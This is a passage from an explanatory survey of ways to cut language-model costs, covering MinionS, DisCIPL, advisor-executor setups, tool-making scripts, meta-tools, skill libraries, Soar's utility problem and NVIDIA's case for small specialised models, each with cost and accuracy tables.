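The second version, MinionS, keeps both the instructions and the texts short. Suppose the question is what percentage of the chip maker AMD's 2015 revenue went on depreciation and amortisation:

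1. GPT-4o gets the question but not the annual report. It writes a short program that cuts the report into pieces and pairs each piece with simple instructions, such as "extract the total revenue for 2015, or abstain if it isn't here".
2. The program runs on the user's machine, where the report is. The small model works through the pairs in parallel. For each, it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains. The program discards the abstentions.
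3. GPT-4o reads what is left and either answers the question or starts another round, perhaps to look more closely at one piece.

A program of fewer than fifteen lines can produce hundreds of these small jobs, so GPT-4o doesn't have to write more when the document is longer. These are the averages over the three kinds of document:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
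| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| MinionS with Llama 8B | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| MinionS with Qwen 3B | 67.6% | $0.039 |
| MinionS with Llama 3B | 66.2% | $0.052 |
| Minion chat with Llama 8B | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Minion chat with Qwen 3B | 23.6% | $0.028 |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | $0 |
| Qwen 3B alone | 14.0% | $0 |

Splitting the task helped Qwen 3B a lot. The model was nearly useless alone and not much better in the chat, but with MinionS it came within five points of GPT-4o's accuracy. A 1B model was too small for this to work well, and MinionS reached only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy with it.

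On these figures, GPT-4o alone is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs more than about $13. The threshold was $0.97 when LangChain switched models, so this result is far better. But Narayan and colleagues count the small model's work as free. That assumption is reasonable if the model runs on a laptop that would otherwise sit idle, but wrong for a company that pays for every call.

The difference can be large, because the small model may read the document many times. Going from 1 instruction per round to 16 raised accuracy by up to 14 points. Judging from GPT-4o's bill, the documents are roughly 93,000 tokens long, so with 16 instructions for every piece, the small model would read about 1.5 million tokens. Even at Haiku 5.5's list price, this would cost $0.15, most of the $0.19 that MinionS saves.

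Prompt caching is now also a strong alternative to MinionS. Once a document of that length is in Opus 5.5's cache, rereading it for another question costs about $0.02, so MinionS is more attractive when people ask one or two questions about each document than when they ask twenty.

It is also hard to determine in advance how finely GPT-4o should divide the work. More than 16 instructions per round lowered accuracy, and the best number varied with the question and the model. Cutting the document into 5-page pieces instead of 100-page ones raised accuracy by 11.7 points but gave GPT-4o 2.4 times as much to read.

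For some questions, a search program can replace the small models. On the financial reports, GPT-4o did better with at least 50 short passages from a keyword search than with the full report. Search did worse at summarising novels, where the relevant material is spread over the whole book. A judge model rated MinionS's summaries nearly as good as those GPT-4o wrote alone, and MinionS reduced the tokens GPT-4o processed from 108,185 to 11,500.

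### DisCIPL, a program that steers the writing

The large model can also control how the small one writes. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, an MIT system in which GPT-4o writes a program and Llama 3.2 1B follows it. The program develops many candidate texts in parallel, 32 in the main comparison, and scores them during generation.

Suppose a sentence must have "Glasgow" at a particular position. The program lets Llama write up to that point, inserts the word and looks up the probability Llama assigns it there. After "The year begins", the probability is very low, so the program drops that candidate sentence and continues with copies of better ones.

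The tests were writing tasks with strict rules. Some demanded sentences or paragraphs with an exact length or with words in fixed places. The "puzzles" included poems, a grant proposal, a shopping list within a budget and a travel itinerary. The table gives the share of texts that followed all the rules, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for comparison:

| Arrangement | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
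|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| DisCIPL | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1 | 95% | 99% | 82% |

DisCIPL beat the model that wrote its programs by a wide margin on sentence tasks, but a judge model gave its sentences only 5.7 out of 10 for coherence, against 9.1 for GPT-4o's. A support desk could use one of these programs to guarantee that a reply contains the order number and stays under 100 words, but the customer might still find the reply odd.

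GPT-4o wrote the programs fairly well when given hand-written programs for other kinds of task as examples. It also wrote a final check for each task, and these checks nearly always agreed with the official ones. It was less good at choosing the size of the steps. It tended to compare candidates after every word, even when an example showed a better way. On one task, this made results worse as the number of candidates grew.

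### What a subagent leaves out

Like any subagent that reads a lot and reports a little, the small models in MinionS save money by leaving things out, and the model that gets the report can't easily tell what is missing. If the small model overlooks the revenue figure, GPT-4o can detect the gap and ask again, but an answer taken from the wrong year looks complete. The citation helps here because a script can check whether the quoted passage is in the document.

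Omissions are harder to deal with when nothing in the subagent's report shows that something is missing. In the refund case, a subagent might summarise the four earlier emails correctly but leave out a clerk's promise to waive the return fee. Nothing in that summary would prompt the large model to request the missing detail. The large model could instruct the subagent to list every promise the shop has made, but it would have to anticipate the need for that list. A general instruction to report anything important would cover more, but small models are bad at following such instructions.

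Subagents also lose some of the benefit of the prompt cache. A Haiku subagent can't use Opus's cache. Even a second Opus can use it only with the same effort setting and exactly the same opening text, according to Martin (2026) in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*. If Opus waits more than five minutes for a subagent's report, its own cache may expire. Writing the conversation to the cache again costs 25 times as much per token as reading it would have.

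### The advisor tool

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool that reverses this arrangement. Sonnet or Haiku runs the whole task as the "executor", and Opus advises it. The executor calls the adviser like any other tool, but doesn't write a question. Anthropic's servers send the adviser the full transcript, and the adviser returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The adviser can't call tools and never answers the user.

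Since the adviser reads everything the executor has fetched, a bad summary can't mislead it. But the adviser can't fetch anything itself. If Haiku never opened the returns policy, Opus can tell Haiku to open it but can't read it. The advice is short, typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor doesn't see the adviser's reasoning.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, developers can't read the advice from Opus 5.5 because it arrives encrypted, while Opus 4.8 returns readable text. If the adviser is overloaded, the executor continues without advice and the request still succeeds, so a desk would have to watch for the error code to know that the advice was missing.

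### Anthropic's own results

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Anthropic states in a footnote that Sonnet alone ran with thinking on, while Sonnet with the adviser ran with thinking off and a special prompt. Some of the saving may come from turning off Sonnet's thinking, and the test can't show how much.

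The Haiku result is a fairer comparison, because thinking was off in both runs and neither used the special prompt. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. With 1,266 questions, chance can't explain a difference that large. The pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, which implies a Sonnet score of about 58%, but cost 85% less per task. Anthropic says the pair costs more than Haiku alone, but not how much more.

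For newer models, Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, at 63% of the price. It gives no score for Sonnet 5 alone, so it's unclear how much the adviser contributed. The documentation adds that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the adviser's.

### An independent test

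Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested the idea at ETH Zurich with Google's models instead of Anthropic's product. Gemini 3 Flash did the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised, usually at most four times per task. The team varied who or what decided when to ask. These are the results on 50 programming tasks and on 40 tasks from a simulated telecom help desk, averaged over three runs:

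| When the cheap model gets advice | Programming | Help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| When the cheap system itself decides to ask | 29.3%, $15.77 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| At random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| At every opportunity, up to four | 34.0%, $21.39 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| By a fixed rule based on Anthropic's guidance | 41.3%, $21.50 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| When a trained controller decides | 48.0%, $22.09 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
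| Expensive model does everything | 62.0%, $45.90 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

The controller, ARIA, is a small table rather than a language model. It sorts each moment into one of 24 situations, based on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the adviser has already given advice. ARIA learned from the results of past tasks which situations justify consulting the adviser, with a small penalty for each consultation.

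If each cost in the table covers one run of the 40 help-desk tasks, ARIA is the cheapest choice overall when a failed case costs between about $0.70 and $7, a range that includes the support desk's $2 per error. ARIA is less clearly ahead on programming. Raising the limit for "every opportunity" from four to ten brought the success rate there to about 55% for about $28. This setting solved more tasks than ARIA and was nearly as good value. The same change lowered the success rate at the help desk.

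FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, which choose a model for the whole task, did slightly worse on programming than a random mix of the two models. A request to fix a bug probably gives little indication of where the work will go wrong.

### Knowing when to ask

Left to itself, the cheap system rarely called the adviser, averaging 0.41 calls per programming task and 0.48 per help-desk task. ARIA averaged 2.78 calls per programming task. The cheap system also called late, with about three quarters of its calls coming in the last third of the task. On help-desk tasks, only 7% of ARIA's calls came that late.

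The requests it did make were well timed. With 0.41 consultations per programming task, the cheap system performed as well as one that made 2.53 at random times. The test is small, but it suggests that a weak model can recognise some of the moments when it needs help but misses most of the others.

Anthropic reports the same weakness in its own models, which tend to consult the adviser too rarely on programming tasks. When Haiku 4.5 hadn't consulted the adviser in its first turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about 7 points. But 98% of the reminded attempts asked for advice immediately, so Haiku was probably following the reminder rather than assessing whether it needed advice. The reminder didn't help Sonnet. On tasks where the executor normally waited until the seventh turn or later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the adviser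 had too little to read.

A stricter prompt, which made Haiku ask for advice before its first change to any file, raised scores by about 7.5 points on programming but lowered them by about 4 on web research. The timing of ARIA's consultations also varied by task. More than half came just before the executor submitted its work on programming tasks, while 82% came in the middle of the conversation on help desk tasks. A help desk agent that used a programming agent's timing rule would probably ask at the wrong moments.

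*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) avoids the problem by giving advice on every input, so the executor never has to request it. The adviser is a small model trained on an executor's past failures, and each piece of advice takes only one inexpensive call. But the advice can only cover the kinds of mistake in the training data.

### Advice that the small model ignores

Well-timed advice doesn't help if the executor doesn't act on it. Ignored advice was the main fault in 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on programming tasks, but this was rare on help-desk tasks. A judge model sorted the failures, and people who checked a sample confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice and not acted on it.

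The fault was most common just before delivery, after the executor had finished its work. Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells the executor to give the advice serious weight, and to consult the adviser again if its own evidence contradicts it. Switching to the large model, as Switchyard does, avoids this failure.

### When asking costs more than answering

Using the adviser for an ordinary support email wastes money. It would read the same 3,000 tokens that Opus reads to write the reply and produce about 1,600 tokens of reasoning and advice, which would cost $0.044 in total. Opus can write the whole reply for $0.02. Anthropic also considers the tool a poor fit for single questions, because there is nothing to plan.

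By contrast, suppose a long refund case takes 20 turns and grows to 30,000 tokens, of which the model writes 10,000. With caching, Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.41 and Haiku 5.5 about $0.01. Asking Opus for advice once at 10,000 tokens and once at the end adds about $0.22 to Haiku's cost, for a total of $0.24. A third consultation halfway through raises the total to $0.35, and a fourth makes using both models more expensive than using Opus alone.

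The adviser accounts for nearly all of the cost, so its settings matter more than the executor's price. On hard reasoning tasks, Anthropic measured 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per consultation. A cap of 2,048 tokens reduced that to between 630 and 840. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but with only 40 tasks per setting, it could have missed a small one. Caching the adviser's input saves money from about the third consultation. Anthropic says that in the coding program Claude Code, the adviser rereads the whole transcript without caching at every consultation.

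A single model may do just as well. Anthropic recommends starting with the most capable model and lowering its effort setting, because a strong model often needs fewer turns. Martin reports a customer-support test that began with Opus 4.8 and ended with Sonnet 5 at low effort, at about a fifth of the cost. Sonnet did worse at first. Claude then read the tickets Sonnet got wrong and added some routing rules and a reference to the refund limit to Sonnet's instructions. On 14 new tickets, Sonnet scored 90.5%, against 78.6% for the original set-up. That is a very small sample, but if an advisor model keeps giving the same advice, a support desk could try adding it to the instructions, where repeating it costs almost nothing.

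## Tool-making models and scripts that replace model calls

Adding repeated advice to a small model's instructions takes little compute, but a model still has to process those instructions for every ticket. When the procedure never changes, as with the parcel lookup, a script written by the large model can do the work without a model call.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested scripts of this kind with two OpenAI models. GPT-4 wrote the scripts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much, used them.

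### A meeting scheduler, step by step

One of their six tasks was to find the earliest time at which two people could meet. Each question listed the free slots of person A and person B on one day and the length of the meeting. The system handled it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 gets three solved questions and writes a general Python function for questions of that kind. If the code crashes, GPT-4 sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
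2. GPT-4 gets three more solved questions and turns each into a test, which calls the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may correct the way the test calls the function, but not the function itself.
3. GPT-4 packages the function with the three tests, which now serve as examples of how to turn a question into a function call.
4. GPT-3.5 reads the package and a new question and writes the call. Python then runs the function and returns the answer.

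The scheduling function compares every free slot of A's with every free slot of B's. The overlap of two slots runs from the later start to the earlier end, and the function returns the first overlap that is long enough. In one example, A and B need an hour and are both free from 12:00 to 12:30, from 13:00 to 13:30 and from 17:30 to 18:00. Each overlap lasts only half an hour, so no slot works.

When different kinds of requests arrive together, another cheap model, the dispatcher, reads descriptions of the existing tools and decides whether one fits. If none does, a large model or a person answers the request, and the system saves the request as an example. Once it has enough examples of the same kind, GPT-4 makes a new tool.

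These were the results on 240 questions per task:

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | Valid tools in five attempts by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% | 3 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 4 |
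| Working out an order from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 3 |

Current models would probably solve most of these puzzles unaided, so the accuracy figures matter less now than the division of labour between making tools and using them. GPT-3.5 failed all five attempts to make a scheduling tool. Its functions for the hard tasks usually failed because they worked only for the examples it had seen. Using a tool was easier, but a model still had to translate the question correctly. On the ordering task, which requires turning each clue into code, GPT-3.5 got a fifth of the questions wrong. Ada, the smallest model tested, got none of the scheduling questions right with the same tool GPT-3.5 used to answer all of them correctly.

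The dispatcher, also GPT-3.5, chose the right tool 95% of the time and correctly decided whether a new tool was needed 96% of the time. But the six tasks look very different from each other. It is much harder to tell apart two emails that need different tools but both begin with "I'm writing about my order".

Three tests are also very few. A function that mishandles one question in ten would pass three random tests 73% of the time. Such tests could easily miss a weakness in the scheduling function, which returns the earliest time only if the free slots are in order. If someone writes "I could do 3 pm, or 10 am" and GPT-3.5 copies the times in that order, the function may return 3 pm when both people are free at 10 am. Cai and colleagues generated their scheduling questions from a template and note the lack of datasets of real requests like these.

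### When a script pays for itself

A script saves money once the large-model calls it has replaced would have cost more than making and running it:

> uses × large-model cost = cost of making + uses × cost of a run
>
> break-even number of uses = cost of making / (large-model cost − cost of a run)

On the invented workload, where a large-model call costs $0.02, a script that costs $20 to make and $0.0001 to run pays for itself after about 1,005 uses. Nearly all of the $20 would pay for a person to specify and check the script, which is about 50 minutes of work at the clerk's wage of $24 an hour. A 2,000-token script costs four cents to write at Opus 5.5's output price, and even several failed attempts would add little.

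The break-even point depends heavily on what the script replaces:

| Call that the script replaces | Cost of the call | Uses needed to recover $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | $0.02 | 1,005 |
| Large model with prompt caching | $0.0105 | 1,923 |
| Small model | $0.001 | 22,222 |

If the desk gets 30,000 parcel questions a month, the script recovers its cost in about a day when it replaces the large model, and in about three weeks when it replaces the small one. For a question that arrives 20 times a month, recovering the cost would take more than four years, even if the script replaced the large model.

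A script that needs rebuilding every 500 uses never pays for itself if each rebuild costs $20, because it saves only $9.95 between rebuilds. The desk could make it worthwhile by spending less than $9.95 on each rebuild, which buys about 25 minutes of the clerk's time.

The cost of a run also includes any model calls around the script. In the design by Cai and colleagues, one small-model call picks the tool and another fills in the details. At $0.001 each, these two calls raise the cost of a run to $0.0021 and the break-even point to about 1,117 uses, which is still reasonable. Wrong answers from a script, like those from a small model, can cost far more than the calls.

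### Turning a web task into a fixed workflow

A script saves more on website tasks, because an agent that controls a browser usually calls a model for every click. If it repeats a five-step task 500 times, it makes 2,500 calls to work out the same five steps. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a system that calls the model once. Chundru works at Selfotix, and the evaluation was internal and used proprietary pages, so outsiders can't repeat it.

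A program first removes scripts, styling and hidden elements from the web page's code, which shortens it by up to 85%. The model reads the remaining code and the user's request, then writes a workflow in JSON, a structured text format. The workflow lists each action and how to find the right button or field, preferably by a stable label rather than by its position on the page. After a person reviews the workflow, a simple program runs it in the browser without any model calls.

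Writing one workflow cost between $0.002 and $0.092, depending on the model:

| Task | Attempts | Usable workflows | Accuracy when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting business listings | 50 | 92% | 98% |
| Filling in forms | 10 | 80% | 95% |
| Identifying a website's software | 50 | 94% | 96% |

Chundru estimates that an agent would cost $150 for 500 repetitions of a five-step extraction task, or $15 with aggressive caching. The $150 assumes 20,000 tokens per step, or 50 million in total, at about $3 per million. At Haiku 5.5's input price, the same tokens would cost $5, so the choice of model accounts for much of the estimated saving. Five dollars is still more than fifty times the cost of the most expensive workflow. An ordinary script written by a model would also avoid the repeated calls. Chundru acknowledges this but argues that a JSON workflow is easier to deploy because it doesn't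 need its own programming environment.

If the site changes and the program can't find a button, the program stops, and a person can correct that one entry in the workflow. Chundru has also designed an automatic repair, in which a model finds the missing button on the changed page and the rest of the workflow stays the same. The paper reports no test of this repair and lists automatic recompilation as future work. Chundru claims that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year but gives no data on how often workflows break.

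Stopping is a good response to a missing button, since an agent that carried on might click the wrong one. But the workflow won't stop if the page looks the same and only its content has changed. If a supplier's site starts listing prices without tax, for example, the workflow will keep copying them. The planned repair would also start when extracted data has the wrong form, but it would miss this change because a price without tax still has the form of a price.

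### Merging repeated steps

A less drastic approach keeps the agent but combines its routine tool calls. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches records of past tasks for tool calls that often follow each other and merges them into a single "meta-tool". A refund agent that always looks up the customer, then the order, then the parcel could get all three with one call, without calling the model between lookups.

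Finding these sequences requires recognising when two tasks have reached the same point by different routes. For example, it doesn't matter whether an agent read the order or the email first, but it does matter whether it issued the refund before or after checking the warehouse. Experts write the rules for deciding this. A program then combines the records into one diagram and picks out a pair of steps that enough tasks share. It keeps adding the next step to the sequence as long as more than half of the tasks at that point take it.

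In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as email and music services, this produced five meta-tools. All of them fetched a stored password and logged in to an app. In VisualWebArena, which simulates three websites, the meta-tools ran a search or posted a comment or review. These were the effects:

| Benchmark and model | Model calls | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.1 | −11.9% | −15.0% | 69.6% → 73.2% |
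| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.6% | −4.2% | 89.3% → 85.7% |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5.1 | −5.6% | −5.7% | 20.9% → 21.5% |
| VisualWebArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −10.2% | −10.2% | 25.0% → 29.2% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues say that meta-tools generally improve success, and they attribute Claude's lower score on AppWorld to chance. But GPT-5.1's gain was the same size as Claude's loss, six of AppWorld's 168 tasks, so chance could explain either change. GPT-OSS, a weaker open model, solved more tasks with meta-tools but made 19% more calls on VisualWebArena's forum site. It often failed to keep track of what it had already done and called a meta-tool again.

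The savings are small enough that the cost of the experts' time matters. On AppWorld, the meta-tools saved about 2.8 cents per task with GPT-5.1 and 0.7 cents with Claude. If writing the rules and tools cost only $20, recovering that would take about 700 tasks with GPT-5.1 or 2,700 with Claude. Abuzakuk and colleagues also had a model write the merging rules. Its rules shrank the diagram considerably, but it could produce so many that checking them might be more work than having an expert do the analysis.

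Meta-tools handle surprises better than a fixed workflow, because the agent keeps its ordinary tools and sees the result of each merged call. On the simulated forum, the search tool types into element 3 and clicks element 4. If a redesign changed those numbers, the tool would type in the wrong place, but the agent could see the odd result and search step by step instead. The experiments did not include a redesigned site, so it is unclear how often an agent would recover. The method also assumes that future tasks will resemble the recorded ones.

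### Agents that save their own shortcuts

An agent can also write shortcuts while it works, without experts or a collection of old records. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 126 tasks that repeat the same steps for several items, such as writing encyclopedia entries for different dog breeds. The agent handles one breed with its basic tools, saves the steps as a short program (a "skill") that takes the breed's name as input, and runs it for the other breeds. Much of the saving comes from passing data between steps inside the program, so the model doesn't have to read and rewrite every intermediate result.

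With skills, GPT-5.2's average cost per task fell from $1.77 to $0.43, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost fell from $1.08 to $0.28, while the open model MiniMax-M2.1 used only 11% fewer tokens. The averages cover only tasks that the agent solved both with and without skills, so they leave out money spent on failures. The benchmark also favours skills because Chen, Gai and colleagues built repetition into every task.

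Reusing skills on other tasks is a tougher test. When the models applied skills from easy tasks to harder ones of the same kind, Claude used 19% fewer tokens and Gemini 3 Pro used 41% fewer.

SkillCraft has several protections against bad skills. It rejects code with syntax errors, and if a skill crashes, it returns the error message and the inputs so the agent can find the cause. It also flags a skill as low quality if more than half of its output fields are "unknown", empty or zero. If no skill fits or one fails, the agent goes back to its basic tools. These checks catch crashes and mostly empty results, but they would miss a skill that fills every field with outdated data.

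Letting skills call other skills made agents less reliable. For example, a basic skill returned an empty temperament field for some rare dog breeds. The skill that called it crashed when it tried to split the missing text into words, which stopped the skill compiling the whole encyclopedia. With nested skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and it used more than twice as many tokens as with simple ones. In many of these runs, at least 95% of skill calls finished without an error, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that the task succeeded.

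### Soar and the cost of finding a shortcut

AI researchers found drawbacks in stored shortcuts decades before language models. Soar, a program designed for general intelligence, solves problems with if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it reaches an impasse, solves a subproblem to find an answer, and stores a new rule called a chunk. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the new rule bypasses both the impasse and the reasoning that followed it.

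Soar builds the rule by tracing the answer back to the facts that produced it. Suppose six facts, A to F, are available and only C, D, E and F contributed to the answer J. The new rule is "if C, D, E and F, then J". Unlike a script written by a language model, the rule automatically includes the conditions for its use. But Soar has to test the conditions of all its rules at every step.

This testing can take more computation than the shortcut saves. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote that a similar system called PRODIGY has to save more computation in total by using learned knowledge than it uses to check whether that knowledge applies. The difficulty of meeting this requirement became known as the utility problem. It affected explanation-based learning in general, the family of methods that turn the explanation of one solved problem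 into a rule for later ones.

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect on eight tasks. These are three of them:

| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in steps | Change in total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (syllogisms) | 10 | 11.6 times fewer | 10.3 times faster |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times fewer | About the same |
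| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 4 times slower |

On the magic square, each step took about 25 times as long after learning, although Soar had added only five rules. The slowdown came from individual rules that could match in a great many ways. For example, a rule about routes through a network may have to test every chain of connected points. If each point has ten neighbours, there are up to 100 chains of two links from a given start and up to 100,000 chains of five. Tambe and colleagues limited what rules could express so that no rule could require so much testing. They also found that such rules were rare, affecting only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history.

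Having many rules turned out to be less of a problem than researchers had expected. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) ran a version of Soar on 200 problems about getting messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more. The matching effort per step did not rise, which they couldn't explain, and later problems took fewer steps. The time per step grew by 0.47 seconds, from 1.28 seconds at the start, and they had not found the cause. They tested only one system on one kind of problem.

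### Large skill libraries

Indirect evidence from language models also suggests that a few bad shortcuts can do more harm than many good ones. In a small test on eight hard tasks, Chen, Gai and colleagues gave the skills written by each of four models to all four. Claude's skills cut token use by 54% to 81%, whichever model used them. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% cut to a 48% increase. This resembles the magic square, where a handful of learned rules made everything slower. The test also supports paying for a strong model to write the tools, even if a cheap one will use them.

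*SkillCraft*'s main comparisons don't vary the number of skills in the library, and Cai and colleagues tested their dispatcher with at most six tools, so these experiments don't show what happens with hundreds of skills or tools.

If each tool has a 100-token description, a dispatcher with a library of 500 tools has to read 50,000 tokens before it handles a request. On Haiku 5.5, that costs half a cent, or five times the price of a small-model call on the invented workload. Caching the descriptions cuts this to a twentieth of a cent, at least while the list of tools stays the same. The dispatcher can still confuse two similar tools, however, and this becomes more likely as the library grows. A desk could limit both the cost and the confusion by deleting scripts that it hardly uses and merging those that overlap.

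### When the assumptions stop holding

About 38% of the rules that Soar learned in the message test were stored answers from a database. They let it solve 42 of the 200 problems without querying the database. But if a staff member had changed departments, the rule would have kept giving the old answer, because Soar's learning adds rules without changing or deleting any.

Scripts fail in the same way. Suppose the shop moves a tenth of its parcels to a new courier, and the order system's "expected date" for those parcels is the day the courier collects them. The lookup script finds a valid date in the usual field and sends it to the customer. It doesn't crash, and it doesn't check the date against what happened to the parcel. With 1,000 parcel questions a day, the desk sends 700 wrong replies in a week. At $2 each, those replies cost $1,400, while the script saves about $600 a month.

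A large model answering the same emails might catch some of these mistakes, for instance when the date has already passed or the customer mentions what the courier told her. But it would repeat many of them, because it reads the date from the same field.

More testing before the script goes into use helps catch faults that are already there. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one request in ten, the desk needs 29 random test cases instead of three. But the lookup script was correct when the desk tested it, and the meaning of the field changed later. To discover that change, the desk would have to repeat the tests on recent parcels, with delivery dates confirmed by the courier.

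Input checks can stop the wrong replies before customers see them. The script could accept only couriers on a known list, which would have caught the new courier on its first day. It could also refuse emails that mention a refund or more than one order number. The meeting scheduler could sort the free slots before comparing them. These checks take almost no computation, but someone has to think of them. A desk that had never used a second courier might not have thought to check the courier's name.

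Requests that fail a check can go to the large model. If 5% fail, the average cost per request rises from $0.0001 to $0.0011, and the $20 script needs about 1,058 uses to pay for itself instead of 1,005. This small extra cost is worth it to avoid forcing unusual emails through the script. The desk should also watch the share of requests that fail, since a sudden rise probably means that something outside the script has changed.

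To catch changes that no check anticipates, the desk can compare a sample of the script's replies with an independent source. Having a large model check ten replies a day against the courier's tracking page, at two cents each, costs about $6 a month. If a tenth of the replies are wrong, the sample has a 65% chance of including at least one wrong reply on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. A fault that affects one reply in a thousand could go unnoticed for months, but it would produce only about 30 wrong replies a month.

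## NVIDIA's plan for turning logged calls into small specialised models

A script can look up a parcel, but the support desk still needs a language model to tell from a freely worded email whether the customer wants a delivery date or a refund. A spin-off model may be enough for that step. This is a small model trained to do a single job from the large model's logged answers. NVIDIA's position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes a general case for spin-off models and gives a procedure for building them.

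### The case for small models

The paper counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The paper's central argument is that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. Long instructions confine the model to one job, so most of its other abilities go unused. The program that calls the model needs every answer in the same format and can stop working if one isn't. A small model trained on that job and format should therefore be good enough for many of the calls. According to the paper, a model with 7 billion parameters is also 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Collecting the training data takes little extra work, since every call leaves behind a prompt and an answer.

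NVIDIA sells the hardware for such models, but according to its project page, the views are the individual researchers' own and not necessarily their employers'.

An appendix estimates how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls | Work that would stay with a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as engineer and tester | 60% | Software architecture, planning, debugging |
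| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations |
| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots and simulated clicks | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

These figures are judgements by the researchers, who described what each agent uses a model for and then named a percentage, without replacing any calls or counting any failures. The highest estimate is for an agent that works from screenshots, although the paper says it does not explicitly consider models that process images.

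Even if the percentages are right, the savings could be much smaller. The hard calls stay with the large model, and they tend to be expensive, as they were in LangChain's test of Switchyard.

### Objections

The paper considers the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. It replies that training can make the small model good enough for the task, that a small model can reason for longer within a given budget, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps anyway. The first reply is the strongest, though a company can fine-tune some large models too. The third assumes that somebody divides the work well. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which responds to the NVIDIA argument, warns that current models may do worse when a developer naively splits a problem among several agents.

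A second objection is that small models can leave machines idle. The seller of a large model can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers, while a small specialised model that sorts one shop's mail gets few requests at night. The shop also needs someone to maintain the model. The paper calls this a valid view and says the answer depends on the case, but predicts that falling set-up costs will favour small models. It also acknowledges that large models may stay ahead simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

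The researchers promised to publish the critiques they received. NVIDIA's correspondence page has one exchange, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. In a friendly letter, Alexei Novikov suggests that the paper should address the view that reasoning models are an alternative to carefully built agents, and adds that many banks cannot send confidential data to an outside company's model. Peter Belcak, the paper's first author, agrees that these are good points. Neither of them discusses whether small models do the work well enough.

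### From logged emails to a trained model

The conversion procedure has six steps. Applied to sorting the support desk's mail, it might go like this:

1. **Log the calls.** The desk records the prompt and the answer each time Opus sorts an email. The paper recommends encrypting the logs and limiting who can read them.
2. **Remove private data.** A program masks names, addresses and card numbers. The paper suggests 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb, so the desk collects 20,000.
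3. **Cluster the calls.** Another program groups similar prompts. It finds that Opus has been doing several jobs, such as sorting emails, extracting order numbers and summarising earlier correspondence. The desk picks sorting.
4. **Choose a small model.** The desk compares candidates by ability, licence and memory use, and settles on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.
5. **Train it.** The model learns to give the category that Opus gave.
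6. **Repeat.** The desk retrains the model, and any router in front of it, as the mail changes.

If the program blanks out every order number during step 2, the logs become useless for training a model to extract order numbers. Replacing each number with an invented one of the same form would avoid this.

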